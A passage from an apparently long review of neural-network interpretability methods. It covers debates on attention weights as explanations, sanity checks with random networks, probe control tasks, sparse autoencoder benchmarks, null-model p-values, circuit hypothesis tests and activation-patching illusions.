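In a further test, people judged whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. For IMDB reviews, they found the words relevant in 84% of cases with the original weights, but in only 12% after the weights were shuffled. Shuffling reduced the network's accuracy on these reviews from 91% to 84%. The original high-weight words were therefore convincing as an explanation, even though the network could still classify most reviews correctly with other weights. On simple questions about short stories, however, shuffling reduced accuracy from 98% to 24%.

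### Which version was refuted?

Rizzo and colleagues cite three of these papers for the claim that research "disproved" the interpretation. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who wrote one of the three, argue that the earlier work "does not disprove the usefulness of attention mechanisms for explainability". Rizzo and colleagues also cite the same three papers in their introduction as examples of results that are "mostly preliminary and anecdotal in nature". Their wording of the interpretation also fails their second criterion because it doesn't define "importance". Experiments can refute only a more exact version, and the 2019 studies tested several such versions.

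| Version of the interpretation | Result in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Ranking words by weight gives nearly the same order as gradients or leave-one-out | False for BiLSTMs, much closer to true for networks that process words separately |
| Removing items by weight is the quickest way to change the decision | Often false for networks that mix information between items |
| No very different weights would give the same prediction | False for many texts |
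| The item with the highest weight usually matters more than a random one | True |
| Changing a trained network's weights makes it perform much worse | True for text pairs, translation and transformers, less so for recurrent networks on single texts |
| People find the words with the highest weights relevant | Mostly true where tested |

Much of the disagreement came from choosing different rows of this table, and no experiment could settle that choice. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, which they thought should rule out very different alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some researchers accept any plausible account of a decision as an explanation, in which case other accounts are no objection.

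Other disagreements were about facts. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how far the weights could change without affecting predictions, but confirmed that alternative weights can give the same predictions. Vashishth and colleagues report that attention agrees with measures of importance on text pairs, but Jain and Wallace found low values of τ there too (0.11 to 0.44). Both may be right, because they used different measures. Vashishth and colleagues compared the top word with a random one, while τ counts every pair of words, including pairs of irrelevant words.

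Rizzo and colleagues are therefore right that nobody should present attention weights as a measure of importance without further evidence. The word "disproved" is accurate for the claim that the weights rank the original words by importance in recurrent text classifiers, but it is too strong for attention in general.

### Attention in current language models

A transformer computes many attention weights for each pair of tokens. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a fairly small language model, has 28 layers with 24 attention heads each, so it computes 672 weights for a token's attention to any earlier token. A researcher has to choose among them or combine them. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports that researchers still commonly treat the weights as indicators of one token's influence on another.

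Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, explain why this can go badly wrong. A token's contribution to an attention layer's output depends on its weight, but also on the size and direction of the list of numbers it supplies, its *value vector*. They define the contribution of token j to the output o as

cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, vⱼ)

where αⱼ is the weight, vⱼ is the value vector, and the cosine is positive if vⱼ points in roughly the same direction as o and negative if it points the opposite way. The contributions add up to 1. As a simple example with single numbers instead of vectors, suppose a token with a weight of 0.7 has a value of −0.2, and another with a weight of 0.3 has a value of 2. The output is −0.14 + 0.60 = 0.46, so the contributions are −0.30 and 1.30. The token that receives most of the attention pulls the output slightly in the wrong direction.

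They compared four measures of importance in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Deepseek-7B. They removed the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest, by setting their value vectors to zero, and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. If a measure is good, removing its top tokens should make predictions much worse, and removing its bottom tokens should have little effect. Contribution weights did best and raw attention did worst. In Llama, attention alone explained only 5.5% of the variance in contributions, although it is one of the factors in the formula for them. When the first token of each text was excluded, attention explained 44.9%, and attention and direction together explained 83.4%.

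The first token is so different because language models often give it a large share of their attention, whatever the token is. Researchers call such tokens *attention sinks*. Cunningham and Muça Cirone left them out of the removal tests to measure the influence of meaningful words. But when they shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in most of Llama's layers, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They propose that the sink cancels out noise from many small attention weights. If so, the first token matters to how the model functions but not to the content of its answer, and anyone asking about "importance" has to specify which kind they mean.

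In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) instead increased the attention that four small language models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Other experiments had suggested that these tokens help models keep track of context. The increase had no significant benefit in two models, seemed to harm a third, and helped the fourth at short distances but harmed it at longer ones. They conclude that these tokens help through the information in their hidden states, not through the amount of attention they receive.

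The intervention was weak, however. It raised attention to the chosen tokens by 16% to 24%, but in OPT-1.3B the average weight rose only from 0.0113 to 0.0131. Dangal and Shakya checked the increase only at a distance of five tokens, and the evidence for the apparent harm comes from two runs.

They also argue that the rate at which attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves a fact. They tested retrieval by giving models four invented facts and checking whether the models ranked the right name above the other three.

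| Model | Fall in average attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

The model whose attention faded least was the best at retrieval, although Dangal and Shakya say that the difference between LLaMA and OPT is the opposite of what fading attention would predict. These figures are not evidence against a connection between fading attention and retrieval, but three models are too few to establish one, especially as GPT-2 is much smaller than the other two.

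Two other studies found that attention did not distinguish success from failure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a certain word. In the cases where models were most likely to use it, average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message in 36 matched cases. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only effective kind received less. Both studies averaged attention over heads, so they could have missed a single head that made the difference. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that observing attention cannot establish what causes a model's behaviour, and recommends intervening on heads.

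Researchers still use attention to measure importance, but more carefully. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats a larger weight as a sign of greater importance only if the token's contribution is positive. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), methods that combine attention with gradients generally work better than attention alone, and tracing attention through all the layers agrees better with ablation than raw weights do.

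Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why anyone still needs attention to measure importance when gradients and similar measures exist, as *Order in the Court* (2021) recounts. One reason is that attention can take less memory and time to compute. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, score each input token by how consistently it receives the highest attention across layers. They report faithfulness comparable to that of more complex methods, with 22% less graphics memory and 30% lower latency. A researcher can use such a score to quickly choose which tokens to investigate, then remove those tokens to check whether the model's output depends on them.

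## How do researchers check that a result is not due to chance or to the method?

Serrano and Smith removed the item with the highest attention weight from a text, and compared the effect with that of removing a random item. A change in the output is hard to interpret without knowing how much removing any item would change it. Interpretation methods need a similar comparison, for example with a network that has learned nothing. If a method produces a convincing map or label for that network, then producing one for a trained network is no evidence of what the trained network learned.

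The best-known warning about chance results comes from brain research. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They also asked it what emotion each person was feeling, according to Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009). Using a standard analysis, they found apparent activity in the salmon's brain. A typical scan contains about 130,000 small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, about 130 voxels will seem active in a brain with no activity. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained.

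A neural network with random weights still passes information about its input from layer to layer, so a method can find real patterns in it. Correcting for the number of tests won't remove these patterns, because they aren't due to chance. Researchers therefore need to run the same method on a *null model*, a comparison system that lacks the mechanism they claim to have found.

### Saliency maps of untrained networks

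A saliency map shades each pixel of an image by how much it supposedly mattered to a prediction. Researchers had often judged such maps by how they looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether the maps changed.

In one test, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, block by block from the output back to the input, and compared each new saliency map with the original. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't explain how the correctly trained network connects images with labels.

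The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map whatever the weights were. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no neural network.

Methods that multiply each pixel's gradient by its value gave mixed results. After researchers randomized the weights in several blocks of a photograph classifier, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map. But the signs of the map's values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against a class, no longer correlated with the signs in the original map. The multiplication explains why the bird stayed visible. A black pixel has a value of 0, so its product is 0 whatever the gradient. If the image is a white digit on a black background, the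 map will show the digit even when the gradients are noise.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much these tests can show. It used images that contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the object that each network needed. In a photograph of a single bird, the relevant object is also the most prominent one, so a good map may look like an edge detector's output. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore still depend on the network. Passing is also weak support for a method. Plain gradients passed the modified test as well, so the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

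### Control tasks for probes

Researchers need a different comparison for probes because a probe itself learns. A probe with enough capacity can learn almost any task from activations that identify the input, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so "cat" might always be tag 7 and "ran" tag 31. A probe can do well on this *control task* only by memorising each word's tag. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

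| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe could memorise nearly any assignment of tags, so its advantage of 0.1 points over the linear probe means very little. For the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe of the same size scored slightly higher on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

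Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which would help a probe memorise their labels.

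*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are quite unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same random tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on the real one. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about a random task, since they contain the identity of the word, which determines its random tag. Selectivity therefore depends partly on the activations as well as on the probe.

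### Sparse autoencoders and random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, another language model read texts that activated it, wrote a label, and then used the label to judge which tokens in further examples activated the feature.

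The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in small models. To check the scoring, Heap and colleagues also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a stable representation. The scores then fell almost to chance.

The labels for the random networks could be accurate, since a feature that responds only to the token "Monday" is correctly labeled "Monday" whether or not training produced it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. It did not grow in random networks, where features tended to respond to one token or a few.

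Some simple algebra shows how a random network can have such features. Suppose an input is a sum of a few feature vectors, x = Σ aⱼfⱼ, where most of the aⱼ are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = Σ aⱼ(Wfⱼ)

with the same few non-zero coefficients. A sparse autoencoder may be able to recover them although no training put them there. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained networks, only that high average scores for labels can't show it.

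Later results support this narrower conclusion. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, includes the same comparison for Pythia-1B. The trained version's labels scored only slightly higher than the random version's, but the trained version did much better on most of the other tests. Some of that advantage may come from the language model rather than the autoencoder, because probes on the model's own activations reached 94% accuracy in the trained version and 84% in the random one.

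In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder and left the trained language model unchanged. They report that the partly random autoencoders scored about the same as ordinary ones on labels (0.87 against 0.90) and on causal edits (0.73 against 0.72), such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for Parisians.

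For causal edits, however, only the mildest version did comparably well. It let each feature's direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction can become 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times any learned direction at right angles to it, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for causal edits fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

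Korznikov and colleagues' probing result is harder to dismiss. With completely fixed directions, a probe using only the best single feature for a concept reached 0.70 at one setting, the same as with an ordinary autoencoder. Each autoencoder for their main model had 73,728 features to choose from, and they note that some will match a concept by chance. This is the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study.

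A good benchmark should also give high scores to methods that succeed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore includes three deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one, which was possible because the data was synthetic and its features were known. A benchmark is too easy if the damaged autoencoders score well on it, and it measures the wrong thing if the perfect one scores poorly.

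### From comparison to test

Méloux and co-authors' *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns these checks into a general statistical test. The researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, builds B null models, and applies the whole method to each of them in the same way as to the trained network. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

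Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with 80% accuracy. The researcher makes 99 networks with random weights, trains a new probe on each, and finds that three of these probes reach 80% or more. Then p = (1 + 3) / (99 + 1) = 0.04. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, it would have a 4% chance of ranking among the top four of the 100 networks.

The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the trained network itself. Without it, a researcher whose null models all scored lower would report p = 0, which no finite number of comparisons can justify. With B null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 null models are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

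Méloux and co-authors tried the test on probes for BERT, comparing them with probes on 100 random versions of the network. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained network, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random versions at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed.

A probe can still read parts of speech from the layers that failed the test, because much of this information is already in the embeddings, before the first layer, and survives a pass through random layers. The negative results therefore do not show that BERT lacks the information, but they do not support the claim that training made those layers better at providing it. For sentiment, the trained network's advantage seemed to grow in later layers, so a sample larger than the 1,000 sentences in this experiment might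 reveal a difference.

### What should the null model keep?

A null model removes some of a network's structure and keeps the rest, and this determines which question the test answers.

| Null model | Question |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Trained embeddings, all later weights random | Does it depend on what the later layers learned? |
| One block random | Does it depend on what that block learned? |
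| An earlier stage of training | Did it appear after that stage? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the probe have found as strong a link with arbitrary labels? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Does it depend on individual neurons? |

Rotating the activations is a suitable control for claims about single neurons, because it mixes the neurons' activations. It would be useless for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to compensate.

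*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses trained embeddings and random later layers to examine a claim that language models contain a map of the world. Probes were used to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, so comparing the later layers only with guessing would have credited them with information the embeddings already contained. After random layers, the figure fell to about 38%, which is the baseline the trained layers have to exceed.

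Some null models are so unlike the real system that any result beats them. *PhysSAE* (2026) examines networks trained to solve the differential equations of physics, looking for physical concepts that vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across points destroys the smoothness, so every concept in the study easily beat its shuffled version. The study therefore required a score above the 95th percentile of scores from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. Mahale's random circuits were likewise a fair comparison only after they were matched for size.

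Researchers can also use two null models to separate explanations that one could not. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can exploit position alone. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which tests whether the probe can tell successes from failures at that position. All 50 main probes beat the second control.

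Researchers can also randomise what they compare a model with. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tests whether a biological model's results agree with known networks of gene regulation. It keeps the model unchanged and rewires each network 999 times, keeping the number of links into and out of each gene the same. This rules out agreement that arises only because some genes have many links, but it doesn't test whether the agreement depends on the model's training.

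### Testing circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Two were the known circuits of compiled transformers, like the one that Miller and colleagues examined. Researchers had found the other four in trained models:

- *induction*, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text
- indirect object identification
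- *greater-than*, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year
- *docstring*, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function

Three strict tests compare a circuit with an ideal one. For *equivalence*, the circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%). For *independence*, the score of the network without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's score. For *minimality*, removing any single edge from the circuit should have a larger effect than removing a single edge from a randomly added path does in most cases.

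| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring result is unclear. The paper describes the circuit as minimal in its main results, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from the random ones.

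The equivalence test is a strange standard because it counts how often the circuit does better than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that is slightly worse on every prompt fails, while one that is much better on half the prompts and much worse on the rest passes. The compiled circuits score exactly the same as their models, so the test can't be applied to them, and they pass by definition.

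In all three strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, and a circuit passes unless the data contradict this. Too little data therefore makes passing easier. The induction circuit passed the independence test with p = 0.669, but its measured dependence was 0.001, the same as for two circuits that failed. Its dataset contained only 40 sequences of text, which may have been too few to detect a dependence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

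Two more flexible tests reverse the burden of proof by requiring a circuit to beat at least 90% of random circuits. All four circuits from trained models approximated the full model better than much larger random circuits did. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits that contained 30% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits that contained 90%.

Shi and colleagues also compared the damage from removing each circuit with the damage from removing a random one of equal size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came only from the rest of the network, but the docstring circuit failed when they could include edges from the circuit under test. Whether the docstring circuit counted as more important than a random circuit therefore depended on where the random circuits came from.

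Circuits that beat random ones were still not precise descriptions. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit, without making either circuit noticeably less faithful. They conclude that the circuits fall short of the ideal but are "far from being random subnetworks".

### What does a small p-value establish?

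A small p-value is evidence against the null model that the researcher chose. If a probe for sentiment does better on a trained network than on random networks, training probably made sentiment easier to read from the activations. The result doesn't show that the network uses this information, or that "sentiment" is the right name for it, since a rival interpretation may beat the same null model equally well. A p-value of 0.04 also doesn't mean that the interpretation has a 96% chance of being true, because by Bayes' rule that chance also depends on the interpretation's prior probability and its rivals.

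The p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. In the geography experiment, the final layers of the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations higher than those of the random networks, but Méloux and co-authors describe the improvement as slight. The random networks' scores varied so little that even a small gain amounted to many standard deviations. Researchers who claim that the later layers build a map of the world should therefore report the increase in explained variance as well as the p-value.

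Even with good null models, testing many layers or features raises the chance that at least one will pass by luck, as in the dead salmon study. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 12 layers, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0042, which no result can reach with fewer than 239 null models. Another method needs fewer null models. It compares the trained network's best score across all layers with each null model's best score across all layers, so every network has the same number of chances to score high by luck.

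## Can an interpretation pass its tests and still be wrong?

An interpretation can be testable, define its variables exactly and pass every test so far, and still be wrong, because a rival may pass the same tests. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. The neuron in Lee and colleagues' translation example might detect doctors or men, because the two coincide in the training data. A sentence about a female doctor separates these interpretations, and adding one about a male nurse also separates them from two more:

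| If the neuron detects | Female doctor | Male nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Active | Inactive |
| Men | Inactive | Active |
| Only people who are both | Inactive | Inactive |
| Anyone who is either | Active | Active |

Lee and colleagues mention a different sentence, "the doctor is the man", but it still describes a male doctor, so all four interpretations predict the same result. The neuron might also respond half as strongly to a female doctor as to a male one. Nothing in training required the network to separate the two properties, so it may have learned a mixture that no ordinary word describes.

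Testing two extra sentences is easy for someone who has thought of the rival interpretations. Often the rival is harder to notice, or the experiment that would expose it is harder to design.

### Four kinds of evidence about an attention head

Researchers often assign a role to an attention head because removing it harms performance on a task, a probe can decode task information from it, and restoring its activation undoes the harm. Quirke (2026) added a stricter test in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*.

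| Evidence | Experiment | A positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the head's output to zero | The behaviour depends on the head |
| Decodability | Train a simple classifier on the head's activation | The activation contains the information |
| Same-prompt repair | Remove the head, then restore its original activation on the same prompt | The model needs the head's contribution at those positions |
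| Transfer | Move the activation to a prompt that asks for a different operation | The activation carries the operation itself |

Quirke tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, on five kinds of problem: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, and times. For each model and kind of problem, Quirke looked for attention heads whose removal hurt performance on that kind more than on the others. Factual questions were added as a control, making 18 combinations of model and question type, and 13 of these had a clearly selective set of five heads. Classifiers could identify the kind of problem from such sets with 76% to 93% accuracy.

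On time arithmetic in Qwen, removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, leaving it with about 15% of its former probability. The largest drop on any other kind of problem was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activation on the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage, while restoring it on the answer repaired 0.06. These results might suggest that this head signals whether to add or subtract.

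In that case, moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the addition prompt's answer more likely. It did, raising that answer's log-probability by 1.209, which multiplies its probability by about 3.4. But the increase was larger, at 1.338, in a control Quirke ran where both prompts specified the same operation in different words. Answers in the wrong format also became more likely. The activation seems to carry general information about its prompt, as expected for a head in the first layer, whose input contains little besides the tokens themselves.

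Another control used prompts with the same answer but different operations, to detect activations that merely promote a certain answer. Quirke reports that restoring the prompt activation repaired at least 82% of the damage for eight heads or sets of heads, but none passed the transfer test. In five cases, the effect was close to zero or in the wrong direction, and in the other three it was no more specific than in the time example.

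A failed transfer is informative only if the test can succeed when there is something to transfer. Quirke therefore tried the test on a *function vector*, an average activation from examples of a task that is known to make a model perform it. Adding the vector raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite. The experiments on heads resemble the second case, because the target prompt still specifies subtraction and all the other heads have access to it.

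Quirke also trained three copies of a tiny transformer to add and subtract. One copy stored the choice of operation compactly, and transferring that state raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two copies had no compact state, so Quirke couldn't use them to check whether the test works.

The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem, and the results for heads have no confidence intervals. Quirke does not claim that the models lack a transferable state. A head may still help other heads choose the operation even if transferring it had no effect. The time example is stronger evidence against the proposed role, because the patch had a large effect but the control's effect was just as large.

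### Patching along a misleading direction

A patch can also create the mechanism that it seems to reveal. Researchers often replace only part of an activation, namely its component along one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and a and b are the activations on two inputs, patching from a into b gives

b + (v·a − v·b)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show what can go wrong with a network that simply copies its input x. It has three hidden neurons with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

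y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first contains x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. An input of 1 gives the activations (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because h₁ differs by 4 between the two runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to h₂.

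Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. Certain heads in layers 7 and 8 indicate whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to copy the other name. The researchers trained a direction in each of two places so that patching along it would reverse the position information. One was the ordinary neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing. The other was the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the average percentage fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

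| What they patched | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by training | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the relevant later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passes all three checks. But in layer 8's neurons, most of the direction's effect depends on a part of it that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing everything in the layer slightly helps the model. This misleading direction also worked on new names and sentence templates, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain it. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

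The same mechanism may explain why Hase and co-authors could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by opening a new route through a layer, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

### Was it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the training method, rejected that description in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later components ignore, so a good direction may include some of this variation. They add that even h₃ in the copying network would fail a test that removes the ignored part. h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

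That figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Rescaling brings the output to 5, so h₃ passes, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling makes the apparent illusion even larger. But the misleading direction then reaches 5 too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction reaches 2.6, which is better than h₃. Either way, the test cannot pick out the misleading direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the two directions' roles.

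The evidence from GPT-2 is better because replacing the entire activation of layer 8's neurons doesn't require deciding which part of a direction counts. This replacement had almost no effect. The neurons could still carry the position information if they contained two signals that cancelled each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because they expect a misleading direction in every such layer between two communicating components, and each of those layers would need a cancelling pair.

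Wu and colleagues also object that the direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a logit difference can halve with little effect, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In that example the model is almost undecided, whereas GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1. A fall of 46.7% in the average logit difference reduces those odds to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in one layer.

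The reply's objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may only have learned to produce one particular answer. The two sides later moved closer to agreement, and Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the original paper's conference version.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the claim is stated exactly. Patching along this direction at layer 8 does shift the model towards the other name, but the model very probably doesn't normally use this direction to carry the name's position.

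### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that an exhaustive search could count its rival interpretations. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first listed every circuit that could compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. Then they looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the labels agreed with the activations. Each circuit allowed an average of 535.8 sets of labels, for a total of 45,543. A diagram in the paper shows only 25 "unique abstractions", with no explanation of the difference.

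A single neuron can have several labels because its activation is a continuous number, while a gate's output is only 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when only B is true, 0.6 when only A is true, and 0.9 when both are true. If activations above 0.2 count as 1, the neuron computes OR. With a threshold of 0.5 it copies A, and with 0.8 it computes AND.

Many of these rival interpretations would fail an intervention test. If the neuron computes OR, then 0.4 and 0.9 both mean "true", and replacing one with the other should not affect the output. Méloux and colleagues did not apply this test to the labelled circuits. They also ran each circuit on its own, which shows that it can compute XOR but not that the whole network relies on it.

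Another part of their search did use interventions, and its results are more troubling. It started from two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. The other checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and accepts either. Méloux and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that matched an algorithm's intermediate steps, meaning that changing a step and changing its neurons always had the same effect on the output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

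Larger networks had more rival interpretations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one match. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

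In these counts, two explanations are rivals if they differ at all in algorithm or location, even by one neuron, so the counts overstate how varied the explanations are. They still show that more than one explanation can get a perfect score. The researchers also studied a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They have not shown how common the problem is in language models, which are far too large to search this way.

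### Matching any network to any algorithm

The search for matching algorithms applies *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have corresponding effects.

One algorithm for indirect object identification has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated, and answers with the other name. For "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the variable is "second" and the answer is Juana. Changing the variable to "first" makes the algorithm answer Kristi. To test the network, a researcher replaces the part of its activation that supposedly stores this variable with the same part from a sentence where the first name is repeated, then checks whether the network also answers Kristi. The *interchange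 intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

The relevant part can be a set of entries in φ(h), where φ is a reversible function applied to the activation h, rather than a particular set of neurons. The researcher computes φ(h), replaces those entries, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. If φ is a rotation, each new entry is a weighted sum of the old ones, but the definition of causal abstraction allows far more complicated functions.

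Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
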